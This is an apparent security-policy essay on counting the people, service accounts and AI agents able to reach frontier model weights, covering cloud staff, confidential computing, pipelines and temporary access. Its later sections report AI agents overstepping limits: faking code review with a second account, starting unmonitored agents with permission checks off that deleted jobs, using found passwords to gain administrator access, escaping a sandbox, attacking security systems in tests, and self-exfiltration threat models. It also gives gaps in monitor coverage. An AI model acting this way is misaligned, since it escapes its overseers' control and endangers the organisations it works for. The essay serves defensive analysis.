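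Serving fleets are harder because their purpose is to send out data. Suppose a one-terabyte model sends its users a million 2-kilobyte answers an hour. That is 48 gigabytes a day, about as much as the SL4 limit would allow one protected group of machines to send in a year for a model of that size. The developer would have to spread the traffic across at least 351 such groups. A looser limit could still let a thief hide stolen data among the answers, so the developer would also need to check that the fleet's output looks like ordinary text. RAND lists large amounts of unreadable output among the anomalies a developer should detect automatically.

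Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's new limits on outgoing data as "preliminary" and experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the limits "over time" until undetected theft became very difficult. Setting them had required it to find out how data leaves its systems, which had already helped it detect and respond to problems. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic was therefore not yet claiming that someone who could read its weights would be unable to get them out.

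These limits rely on the weights being large, so they do little to protect a developer's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed out in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that research methods and design ideas can leak in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Someone who can't steal the weights because of these limits might still leave with the method for training a similar model.

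A count for insider risk should still take the limits into account, because it concerns people who could copy the weights out alone. But a published number that leaves out everyone a limit would stop is accurate only while the limit works. Suppose that 4 of the 98 people at the second invented developer can change the limit or are exempt from it, and the developer publishes "4 people". If an engineer then raised the limit for a large data transfer and forgot to lower it, the true number would rise to 98 even though nobody's permissions had changed. This kind of lapse is realistic, since Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them among its next steps.

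The developer should therefore publish both numbers and describe the limit beside them, including how much data it allows out, whether that applies to each person or to everyone together, and which connections it covers. It should separately count the network engineers who can change the limit but can't read the weights. If there are 6 of them, each could work with any of the 94 people whom the limit stops, so there are 564 pairs who could take the weights out by working together.

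## Counting cloud, data-centre and hardware-vendor staff

The hypothetical developer's count of 54 includes only its own employees. Its serving machines belong to a cloud company, and 30 of that company's technicians can open them to replace parts. Other employees of the cloud company maintain the software the model runs on, and the chip makers supply updates and repair crews. The developer didn't hire any of these people and may not know their names, so a search of its own permissions won't find them.

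Outside staff fall into six groups, according to their contact with the model:

- *Service operators* run the cloud product through which customers use the model.
- *Host administrators* manage the physical machines underneath, including the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers.
- *Technicians* work in the building, as do guards and visiting repair crews.
- *Remote support engineers* investigate faults from elsewhere, for the cloud company or a hardware vendor.
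- *Chip and firmware engineers* design the hardware and write its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.
- *Executives* can give orders to anyone else at their company.

### Where Amazon keeps Claude

When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, the model runs in cloud accounts that Amazon owns. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock keeps a separate Model Deployment Account for each model provider in each AWS Region (a geographic cluster of data centres). When a provider delivers a model, Bedrock copies the provider's "inference and training software" into these accounts. The page doesn't mention weights, but the copy presumably includes them, since the software can't answer a prompt without them.

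The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts that hold its copies of Claude, and model providers have no access to these accounts. Amazon presents this as a protection for customers, because it stops providers from reading customers' prompts. It also stops Anthropic's employees from reaching the copies through these accounts, although some Amazon employees might be able to. Anthropic can't export the accounts' permissions and search them for chains that lead to the weights, so it has to rely on what Amazon tells it about who has access.

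A model available in ten Regions has ten of these accounts. If one team runs them all, ten accounts involve no more service operators than one account would. But each Region has its own buildings, so the number of technicians grows with each Region.

It is unclear how far Anthropic's published controls extend into these accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among six categories of attack, but none of its ten "notable" controls concerns buildings or technicians, though there may be others it doesn't list. One of the ten allows only Anthropic-managed devices to authenticate to systems containing weights, and an Amazon engineer logging in to a Bedrock account would presumably use an Amazon device. Perhaps nobody at Amazon can log in, or Amazon has an equivalent rule, or the control covers only systems that Anthropic runs.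 Jason Clinton's assurance that Anthropic makes no exceptions for cloud partners suggests one of the first two explanations.

### What Amazon says its staff can't do

Amazon's rented machines run on the Nitro system, a combination of custom hardware and a stripped-down hypervisor that Amazon introduced in 2017. AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. It says that even the most privileged operators can only use a limited set of administrative APIs, which log every request and give no access to customer data. Amazon engineer Anthony Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro has no equivalent of a root user. If these claims are right, a count of people who can reach loaded weights need not include Amazon's host administrators.

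Nitro protects a cloud account from Amazon's host administrators, but not from the account owner's staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with highly sensitive data to consider shutting out their own operators too. The Bedrock team owns the account that holds Bedrock's copies of Claude, so Nitro alone wouldn't stop Bedrock's operators from reaching the weights.

In December 2025, Amazon described Mantle, a new engine for running models on Bedrock that extends the restriction to service operators. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that Amazon normally gives operators access only to the systems a task requires, and only for as long as they need it. On Mantle, no operator can sign in to the underlying machines. Amazon has left out the usual tools for remote login, and software updates need a verified signature to run. Mantle supports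 the latest Claude models, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*.

The number of service operators who can log in to machines running the latest Claude models could therefore be zero. Before using that figure, a developer would need to check whether any copies of its weights still run on Bedrock's older engine, where the count might differ. It would also need to know who can approve a software update for Mantle, because an approved program can read whatever else is on the machine.

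Amazon words most of these promises in terms of customer data, such as prompts and answers. The Mantle post mentions weights only once, saying that the services handling them have extra assurance from signed measurements of their software. A ban on signing in should protect weights as well as it protects prompts. But it isn't clear that the promise covers systems that handle weights but not prompts, such as whatever copies a newly delivered model into each Region. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides for a conference on confidential computing, does say that a model must run without exposing its weights to operators, but lists this as one of the challenges of AI, not as a guarantee about Bedrock.

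None of this is evidence about Google or Microsoft, which have their own hardware, staff and procedures. Even if no Amazon staff had access, the total number of outside staff with access could still be above zero.

### What NCC Group examined

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in late 2022 to review its claims about Nitro. The resulting report by Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, its Spanish edition, assesses seven claims:

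1. Amazon's employees have no mechanism for logging in to the host.
2. No administrative API can reach customer content on the host.
3. Employees have no mechanism for reading customer content on the machine's own storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
4. Employees have no mechanism for reading encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
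6. The system always logs access to those APIs.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

NCC Group concluded that Nitro's design fully supports all seven claims. It also found that operators can interact with the hosts only through the administrative APIs, and that no other Amazon employee can use those APIs. Operators' login tokens expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect. The design also rules out emergency procedures for bypassing the protections, which would add people to the count. NCC Group judged that a malicious operator could at most cause damage similar to a small hardware failure.

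The review covered the APIs, the people who use them, and the process for writing and deploying the software. It did not cover the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or their software, or physical security. It either excluded attackers with physical access or deferred them to other work. The reviewers interviewed Amazon's engineers and read documents Amazon supplied, but did no hands-on testing. They warned that they couldn't vouch for the accuracy of Amazon's information or confirm that the system matched its design.

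Liguori's announcement quotes the report's finding that there were no gaps "as a matter of design", but also says the report "validates" the seven statements, which is a little too strong for a review based on interviews and documents. The review is good evidence that Amazon designed Nitro to keep the number of people with access at zero, but weaker evidence that the number is zero.

The NCC Group review also doesn't cover Bedrock's own staff, and it predates Mantle. AWS has since published another NCC Group review, of its service for running Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. A developer relying on such a review should check that it covers the service holding the developer's weights.

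Redford and Kuan also give some weight to incentives, arguing that Amazon's employees have no reason to have access to customers' data and that such access would go against the company's business goals. This is persuasive for a hospital or bank that rents Amazon's machines, but less so for a developer whose weights might be valuable to the cloud company itself, which was Habryka's worry.

Amazon has since worked on one part of the system that NCC Group left out. According to Wilson, the Nitro Isolation Engine, launched in 2026, comes with 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof that one virtual machine can't obtain information from another without authorisation. This is much stronger evidence than an interview, but it covers only isolation between virtual machines. A proof about software also normally assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

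### Whether possession of the machine is enough

None of the seven claims contradicts Habryka's argument that a team with a cloud executive's backing could extract the weights. They concern logins, APIs, stored data, network traffic and software, and his argument was mostly about physical access to the machines. Wilson's slides say the Nitro security chip protects against physical attacks, but don't specify which ones or how much time and equipment the attackers would have.

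So Amazon and Habryka could both be right. Amazon's employees may be unable to reach the weights through the company's normal systems, while a skilled team with its employer's backing might still get them from the machines. Karnofsky gave no technical reasons for his guess that theft would be difficult, and Habryka didn't show how a team would do it.

People with physical access to the hardware differ in how easily they could obtain the weights. A technician who takes home an encrypted drive can't use its contents without the key. Loaded weights disappear from a machine's memory soon after it loses power, so removing a part during a repair probably yields little. Someone would have to tamper with a running machine, or alter one so that it exposed the weights later. That requires skill, equipment and unsupervised time, and a single machine may hold only part of a large model. A lone technician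 on an ordinary shift is unlikely to obtain a complete copy. A team that controls the building has a much better chance, though nobody in the November discussion estimated that chance.

Stopping someone from carrying hardware out of a data centre takes physical controls, because limits on outgoing network traffic don't help. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists constant monitoring, bans on bringing in or taking out devices that can hold data, rules for destroying data, and two-person rules. It also proposes research on tamper-evident systems and on remote switches that could isolate or wipe a data centre. These controls increase the number of people a thief needs. But a cloud company's executives could relax any controls the company operates, so those controls protect better against a dishonest technician than against the company itself.

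### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to shield loaded weights even from the people who run or own the machine. Designs differ, but the process would look roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts what it writes to protected memory, with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
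3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer can vouch for. The signed statement is called an *attestation*.
4. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the service releases the decryption key in a form that only that machine can use.
6. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

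An administrator who reads the machine's memory from outside sees only encrypted data. If an administrator changes the software, its fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key. A model that runs on accelerators needs the same protection on those chips. OpenAI described how a graphics processor could prove its identity and receive weights encrypted specifically for it, so the weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip.

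Confidential computing changes who belongs in the count. Host administrators drop out unless they can also approve software. People who maintain the list of approved software are added, because they could approve a program that leaks the weights, and so are people who can change the key service's rules. For example, if 40 host administrators look after a fleet and the developer adopts confidential computing, none of the 40 can read the weights any more, but 5 people can edit the approved list and 3 others control the key service. The count falls from 40 to 8. If every change needs a second person, the number who could get the weights alone is zero.

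It matters which company employs those 8. If the developer runs the key service and approves the software, the cloud company's staff would have to break the hardware's protections to get the weights. If the cloud company does both, confidential computing protects the weights from most of its staff but not from the company as a whole. The Mantle post says that signed measurements back the services that handle weights, but doesn't explain who checks the measurements or who can approve new software. Amazon may well do both, since Bedrock's deployment accounts belong to it.

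The company that made the hardware matters too. Mantle's measurements come from a Nitro component that Amazon supplies. An attestation from that component is useful evidence that an Amazon engineer hasn't changed the software, but much weaker evidence that Habryka's executive hasn't, because the executive's company designed the component that signs it. If another manufacturer made the processor, a thief might need help from both companies, although the cloud company would still possess the machine.

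Encrypting memory also makes physical attacks harder, but doesn't rule them out. Data moves between processors, memory and accelerators, and a gap in protection on any of these links could expose the weights to someone with the right equipment. Attestation alone doesn't close these gaps, because it shows which software started, not whether someone is tampering with the wiring. A developer should ask whether its provider's hardware encrypts memory and the links between chips, and whether the vendor claims any protection against an attacker with physical access to the machine.

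In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that early versions of confidential computing for graphics processors were only just reaching the market, and that using it for large language models would require investment in hardware and software. It noted that the versions for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities and expected the same of the new ones. Amazon's tools have advanced since then. Wilson dates attestation for customers' virtual machines to 2025 and says that Nitro's design also enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators. But some machines in a serving fleet may not use these protections, and if even one older cluster lacks them, its host administrators still have to be counted.

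### A rule for each group

These rules assume that the count covers everyone who could obtain a usable copy of the weights, whoever employs them. They apply whether or not a cloud company's staff are "insiders" under Anthropic's policy.

| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
| Service operators | Count those who can log in to an account or machine that holds usable weights. Count separately those who can only approve software for it. |
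| Host administrators | Count, unless there is evidence that they can't read the machines' memory |
| Technicians, guards and repair crews | Count separately, for each site |
| Remote support engineers | Count those who can open a session on the machines, receive memory dumps or restore access to the key. Leave out the rest. |
| Chip and firmware engineers | Leave out as a supply chain risk, but name the companies |
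| Executives | Leave out as individuals, but list the companies whose management could order a theft |

The burden of proof is on the provider, so a developer that knows nothing about a provider's arrangements should assume that the provider's host administrators can read memory. Amazon's documents and the NCC Group review are probably enough to move Nitro administrators to a separate line, with the reason stated. A firm count of zero would also require a test of the system.

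Support engineers are easy to overlook because they usually work on one fault at a time. If the invented developer sends a chip maker a memory dump that contains weights, everyone there who can open the dump has a copy of the weights. If a cloud company's support team can restore a customer's control over an encryption key, as AWS can when a customer locks itself out, the people who can approve the change count among those who need help to get the weights, since they would also need the encrypted file.

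Executives are the hardest group to count. Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka about the scenario on Twitter, replied that stealing a customer's weights would be a felony and could ruin the company, so no executive would do it. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. Both arguments are about whether an executive would order a theft, but the count includes people who are able to steal the weights, whether or not they would. An executive would need other people to follow the order, and if giving orders counts as access, every manager between the executive and the technician would qualify too. A list of companies conveys the same risk without that problem. For Claude, it would include at least Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

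### Why technicians need their own line

Suppose a third invented developer has 60 employees with access to its weights and uses two cloud companies. At the first, nobody can log in to the serving machines, but 15 engineers can approve software updates, and each update requires two people. At the second, 40 service operators and 25 host administrators can log in. Together, the two companies employ 2,000 technicians at the sites concerned. The main count is 60 + 40 + 25 = 125, with separate lines for the 15 approvers and the 2,000 technicians. A developer that counted only its own staff would report 60, and one that counted everybody would report 2,140.

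The figure of 2,140 is complete but misleading, because it counts a technician the same as an engineer with a login. Suppose each of the 125 engineers has a one in 1,000 chance each year of being behind a successful theft, and each of the 2,000 technicians has a one in 100,000 chance. Both rates are invented, and all chances are assumed to be independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 12 per cent for the engineers and about 2 per cent for the technicians. If the technicians had the same rate as the engineers, the chance for the two groups together would be 88 per cent. At the lower rate, the technicians make up 94 per cent of the people in the two groups but only a small part of the risk.

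A developer could justify leaving technicians out altogether if it showed that their chances were that low, but nobody has published such a rate for technicians around AI models. The independence assumption also fails if a cloud company directs them as a team. And the same technicians might become more dangerous as models become more valuable. Listing technicians on a separate line lets readers apply their own estimate.

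The first invented developer's count is 54 employees and 30 technicians, listed on separate lines. The developer also needs figures for its cloud company's service operators and host administrators. Until it gets them, it should mark both groups "unknown", because readers would take an omission as zero.

### What a developer can find out from its provider

Public documentation, such as Amazon's pages on Nitro and Bedrock, is the easiest evidence to get. It describes how a service is supposed to work and gives a developer specific claims to ask about, but it usually doesn't include a headcount.

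A contract can turn these claims into obligations. AWS commits in its customer agreement and service terms to preventing its staff from accessing customer data for unauthorised purposes, and Wilson says the terms include the restrictions on operator access. A developer selling its model through Bedrock is a supplier as well as a customer, so it should check that its contract covers the weights and not just "customer data". Even then, the contract would give it grounds for a legal claim after a theft but would not prove that nobody has access.

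Independent audits can test whether controls work in practice, for example whether a provider approves and removes access as it says it does. NCC Group's design review did not attempt this. OpenAI wanted cloud providers to meet existing security standards and expected new ones specific to AI, but such standards don't normally require a provider to tell customers how many people can reach a particular file.

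For that, a developer has to ask directly. It could request the following figures for each site or service that holds its weights, all as of the same date:

- how many people can log in to the accounts and machines, including those who would have to request access
- how many can approve software that runs beside the weights, and how many approvals each change needs
- how many can enter the rooms where the machines are, and whether they work alone
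- how many support engineers, including those at hardware vendors, can receive data from the machines

Providers may not want to give names, for privacy or security reasons, but a headcount doesn't need them. A provider could give totals and let an auditor check them against its records and remove duplicates between groups. A large provider might still refuse a small developer, but it would have more reason to answer one whose models bring in a lot of business.

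If the developer's own key service releases the weights only to approved software, attestation lets the developer see which machines received the key and what they were running. This is better evidence than a provider's description, but it still depends on the hardware maker and does not show who has physical access to the machines.

With the provider's permission, a developer could also pay an outside team to try to steal a dummy model from a test machine. A failed attempt would not prove that theft is impossible, but the test would cover the physical attacks that NCC Group left out. The team should have a technician's access in one test and the access a cooperative provider could arrange in another, since the results might differ greatly.

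Anthropic probably knows more about its providers than it has published. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in Habryka's discussion, required it to document how models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with "a different set of safeguards". Those documents might include how many people at each provider can reach the weights, or they might only describe controls. Anthropic could publish a total for its three cloud partners without revealing which had the most people or how any of them protects its machines.

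## Counting service accounts, deployment pipelines and AI agents

Software reads model weights far more often than people do. A training job reloads its last checkpoint after a fault, an evaluation job loads the weights to test the model, a copying job sends them to another site, and each machine that serves the model fetches them when it starts. All of these programs log in with service accounts. A developer could search its employees' permissions for chains that lead to the weights, question its cloud providers, and still miss an engineer who can reach the weights only by changing what one of these programs does.

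### Finding the people behind a service account

The most direct way to control a service account is to log in with its credentials. Some accounts use a long-lived secret key stored in a file, and anyone who can read the file can act as the account. Other systems issue a credential to each program when it starts. These credentials expire within hours, so a stolen one soon stops working.

A person who can't log in as a service account may still be able to change the code that runs under it. Permission to start the program matters only if the person can also choose its code, settings or output destination. An operator who can only restart a model server gains no access to the weights, but someone who can choose where a copying job sends them may be able to obtain them without writing any code. Identity administrators can also gain access by issuing the account a new credential or attaching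 it to a different program.

A developer can turn this into a procedure:

1. List every non-human identity that can read usable weights, including those that run on machines holding loaded weights.
2. For each one, find who can log in as it.
3. Find who can change the code it runs, including scripts and settings kept outside the main code store.
4. Find who can start it with code, settings or a destination of their choice.
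5. Find who can issue its credential.
6. If any answer is another piece of software, repeat steps 2 to 5 for that software.
7. Match the results to names, drop the people already counted, and add the rest to the human count. Report the number of software identities separately.

Suppose a fourth invented developer has found 60 people with access through their own permissions or administrator rights, and then examines five service accounts.

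| Service account | Can log in as it | Can change its code | Can start it on their own terms | Can issue its credential | Not yet counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | 2 | 35 | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Evaluation job | 0 | 50 | 20 | 4 | 31 |
| Copying job | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Model server | 0 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Converter for smaller versions | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The same 4 identity administrators appear in every row, but the last column counts each person only once. The human count rises from 60 to 116. More than half of the increase comes from the evaluation job, because many people write tests and the developer never treated the tests as sensitive code.

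The developer should report the five software identities beside the 116 people, but the smaller figure can mislead. Merging the five accounts into one would lower the count, but it would also give everyone who controlled any of them the rights of all five. One account can also log in from 10,000 machines at once.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. The reported results include fewer "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customer data, but Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts before or after. It also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without that verification, a list of software identities is of little use, because a program might get data from a service that does not check which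 program is calling.

### Code review and signed builds

Step 6 of the procedure usually leads to a *deployment pipeline*, the series of automated steps that carries a change in code to the machines that run it. A well-controlled pipeline works roughly like this:

1. An engineer proposes a change.
2. A colleague reads it and approves it, and the change joins the shared code.
3. A build service turns the shared code into a program and signs it. The signature shows that the program came from that service and that nobody has altered it since.
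4. Deployment software sends the program to the machines.
5. Each machine checks the signature before it runs the program under the service account.

The final check stops an engineer from skipping review by starting an unreviewed program under the same account. An engineer who can only write code therefore needs somebody else's approval to reach the weights.

Suppose 45 of the fourth developer's 56 additional people are on the list only because they can change or choose the code a job runs. Reviews and signature checks on all five accounts would move those 45 to the line for people who need help. Three engineers who run the build service and can sign anything would join the main count, unless they were already in it. If all three were new to the count, the number who can act alone would fall from 116 to 74.

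That figure is probably too optimistic, because researchers change experimental code many times a day and can't wait for a colleague each time. If the developer applies the checks only to the copying job, the model server and the converter, and those rows account for 15 of the 45, the count falls to 104. Training and evaluation need a different remedy, such as a restricted interface.

Signed builds also don't help if the approved program accepts instructions that expose the weights. A reviewed copying job will still send the weights to whatever destination is in its settings, so the settings need the same review as the code.

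### When a reviewer counts

A reviewer who can only approve other people's changes needs an author to cooperate or make a mistake, so that reviewer belongs on the line for people who need help. The reviewer moves to the main count if the rules let one person complete the whole sequence, which happens when reviewers can approve their own changes, edit a change after a colleague has approved it, or alter the rule that requires approval.

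One person who controls two accounts can also satisfy a pipeline that requires two accounts to agree. In July 2026, an AI agent used two accounts this way during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. According to rud.is, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval.

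Automated review also complicates the count. Anthropic now has software review changes to its infrastructure code before they merge. The count stays the same if a human reviewer still has to approve each change. If the software replaces the human reviewer, the author no longer needs a colleague's approval, and the AI developer has to decide whether the software is reliable enough to keep the author off the main list. Anyone who can edit the software's instructions or override its decision belongs on that list either way.

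Developers have a strong incentive to replace human reviewers because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers can also be careless. Anthropic found that they had in some cases dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, so the flawed ones stayed in use too long. Those warnings concerned the quality of the tasks, not access to weights, but hurried reviewers could approve a code change just as carelessly. A developer that relies on review to shorten its access list should therefore plant harmless faults and measure how many its reviewers catch.

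### AI agents working with an employee's rights

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step and carries it out by running commands, editing files or calling other programs. An agent doesn't automatically have access to its model's weights, because its commands normally run on a different machine, under whatever account its user or developer has chosen. That account is often the employee's own, in which case the permission records show one identity even if the employee is running twenty agents.

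Companies have quickly given agents much more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) states that a year earlier the company would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview found that staff used the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. The evaluation organisation METR found that Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Employees don't watch most of a session that long. But at OpenAI, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone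 on the road to self-improving AI*.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or cover it with automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and those agents were not monitored either. One of them deleted many jobs. As rud.is points out, Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion, not from a detection system.

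Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing permission checks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company's admission that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters.

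"Very sensitive resources" may or may not include model weights, so this is not a confirmed case of weights at risk. Still, a headcount alone would have missed the problem, because it would have recorded one employee with permission to use the cluster before, during and after the episode. The problem was discovered because deleting jobs disrupted other people's work. Reading a file causes no such disruption, so an agent that had opened weights on such a cluster might have gone unnoticed.

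Where monitoring exists, its coverage varies widely. According to rud.is, Anthropic's main monitor examines 25 per cent of the impactful actions that agents take through common coding tools, but 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools. If an agent took ten harmful actions and the monitor selected actions for examination independently, the chance of it examining at least one would be about 94 per cent at the higher rate (1 − 0.75¹⁰) and about 2 per cent at the lower rate (1 − 0.998¹⁰). The monitor would still have to recognise the action as harmful.

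Anthropic's own case that the risk is low depends partly on these rates. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises one argument for this, which is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many attempts would be monitored, and Anthropic would detect at least one and respond. This reasoning is sound for the common coding tools, but it is weak where the rate is 0.2 per cent and fails for the employee in the deletion episode, whose agents had no monitoring.

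### Agents that exceed their user's rights

An agent that works under an employee's account should have no more access than the employee, but in several incidents in 2026 agents gained more. In January, during a security exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached an outside organisation's machine through a misconfigured test environment. It found a password in a file, used it to gain administrator access and collected more credentials, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026). The model apparently mistook the machine for part of the exercise.

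Nobody could have predicted this access from permission records. In a count of effective access, an agent's reach includes its account's rights and any credential it can find from where it runs. People can find stray passwords too, but an agent may search every file it can open during an ordinary task. Anthropic's new guidance for outside testers recommends keeping API keys outside the environment where the agent works.

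Help Net Security reports that agents also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. After discovering this, OpenAI on 20 July 2026 shut down the service that it used for training in containers, which are isolated packages in which programs run. The same agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On 29 July OpenAI was still working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in its network and elsewhere.

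OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions that followed. OpenAI first paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It now requires stronger sandboxing for any workload that executes model-written code and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

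On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had restarted its largest held-back training run but was still delaying some smaller experiments. Neither post gives the number of accounts or workloads that can read weights.

Code that a model writes during a training run often executes before anyone has read it. If it runs inside a job that has loaded the weights, the model has access under the same rule as a researcher who submits their own code to run alongside the weights. If the code instead runs in a sandbox with no weights and no credential that leads to them, the agent is not counted. That exclusion is valid only while the sandbox contains the agent, and in July OpenAI's agents got out of one through a previously unknown flaw.

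### User, service account or insider

The simplest approach is to count an agent as its user. If an employee starts an agent under their own account, the employee is responsible for it and the count stays at one. This suits a published headcount, which would otherwise rise and fall by thousands as employees start and stop agents. It also correctly identifies who can deliberately misuse the agent, since the employee could do the same things without it.

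Attributing each agent to an employee is less satisfactory for estimating risk. An employee can supervise one agent closely but not fifty, and an honest employee's agent can still do harm by mistake. Strangers may also influence an agent by planting instructions in the web pages and documents it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic considered this risk in connection with weapons research and argued that if hijacking agents in this way worked reliably, criminals would already be doing it at scale to get free use of the models, and no significant operation of that kind seems to exist. The argument is weaker for stolen weights, because a thief might need to hijack an agent only once, rather than repeatedly as for free use, and would have good reason to hide it.

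Treating the agent as a service account fixes some of these problems. The developer gives the agent its own identity, with fewer rights than its user, and logs what it does under that name. Someone counting access can then follow the procedure for service accounts, treating the agent's instructions as part of its code. In the deletion episode, that would have led them to the old instructions and to whoever could edit them.

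An AI agent can also add people to the count if it has more access rights than the people who instruct it. Suppose the fourth developer lets 200 employees send requests to a shared agent whose account can read the weights. Each of them can start the agent with whatever instructions they choose, so all 200 belong in the count unless something prevents the agent from passing the weights on.

AI agents resemble service accounts but are less predictable. A reviewer can read a copying job's code and know fairly well what it will do, whereas an agent can act differently on different days under the same instructions. Code review can therefore take a programmer off the list of those who can act alone, but reviewing an agent's instructions can't take the agent off that list.

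Anthropic's threat model comes closest to treating the agent as an insider. It concerns a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization" that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions. In one of its eight pathways, *self-exfiltration*, a model obtains its own weights and runs itself on outside computers. Anthropic considers this unlikely to succeed, partly because it thinks its models are poor at acting covertly. Thezvi is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future attempts. Anthropic's security staff now list models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks they have to guard against.

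The number of agents running indicates how large an incident could be more reliably than how likely one is. Suppose 2,000 agents had access to weights, each with the same invented one in 100,000 chance a year of making an attempt as the 2,000 technicians. If the agents acted independently, the risk of at least one attempt would again be about 2 per cent a year. But all 2,000 may run on the same model and share its flaws. In the extreme case, either all of them try or none do, so the chance of an attempt is only one in 100,000, but the attempt would involve 2,000 agents at once. The number of distinct models therefore matters more for likelihood.

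Developers can test a model's behaviour in ways they can't test an employee's. OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and the newer Astra never did. These results don't give a yearly rate of theft, and a model might behave differently in ordinary work, but they are better evidence than anyone has published about the honesty of on-call engineers.

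The service account is the best basis for most published counts. The developer would count the people who control each agent's account among the humans, list the account among the software identities, and state how many agents can run under it at once and on which models. If an agent still uses an employee's login, the developer should note this in the employee's entry. Suppose 40 of the fourth developer's 116 people each run up to 25 agents under their own accounts. The developer would report 116 people, 5 software identities, and up to 1,000 agents with the same rights as those 40 people. If it then moved the agents to an account that can't read the weights, the number of agents with access would fall to zero, and all 40 people would keep their access.

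## Counting permanent, temporary and emergency access

The 116 people who can reach the fourth invented developer's weights may all be able to open them at any moment, or most may have to request access first and lose it a few hours later. The total is 116 either way, so a count also has to record when each person's access is active.

Besides standing and temporary access, a developer may give some staff *emergency access*, the right to skip normal approval during an outage or other incident. One person can have all three. An engineer might have standing access to the serving machines, request temporary access to the storage folder, and be able to skip approval during an outage.

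### How a temporary grant works

Systems for temporary access, also called just-in-time access, differ in detail but usually follow these steps:

1. The developer decides who is eligible, for example everyone on a research team.
2. An eligible employee requests a role, gives a reason and states how long the work will take.
3. Software checks the employee's eligibility and device, and may ask a colleague to approve.
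4. The software adds the employee to the role, or issues a credential with an expiry time, and records the grant.
5. When the time runs out, the employee loses the role or the credential stops working, unless the employee has renewed the grant.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes such a service, AccessManager, which the company built for its research supercomputers. OpenAI wrote a policy for each resource that set who could approve requests and how strict the process was. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one party. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless the employee renewed them.

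AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest roles. When an employee searched for a resource, the model proposed a specific role that would open it, and people checked the choice. The count can change considerably depending on what else the role opens. If the only role that opens the training logs also opens the weights folder, everyone who needs the logs has access to the weights.

OpenAI didn't publish how long the grants lasted or who was eligible for them. A grant that lasts 90 days and renews easily is close to standing access. If any employee may submit a request, counting everyone eligible to do so gives the size of the company. A more useful count covers the people whose requests the policy would normally allow, plus anyone who can edit the policy.

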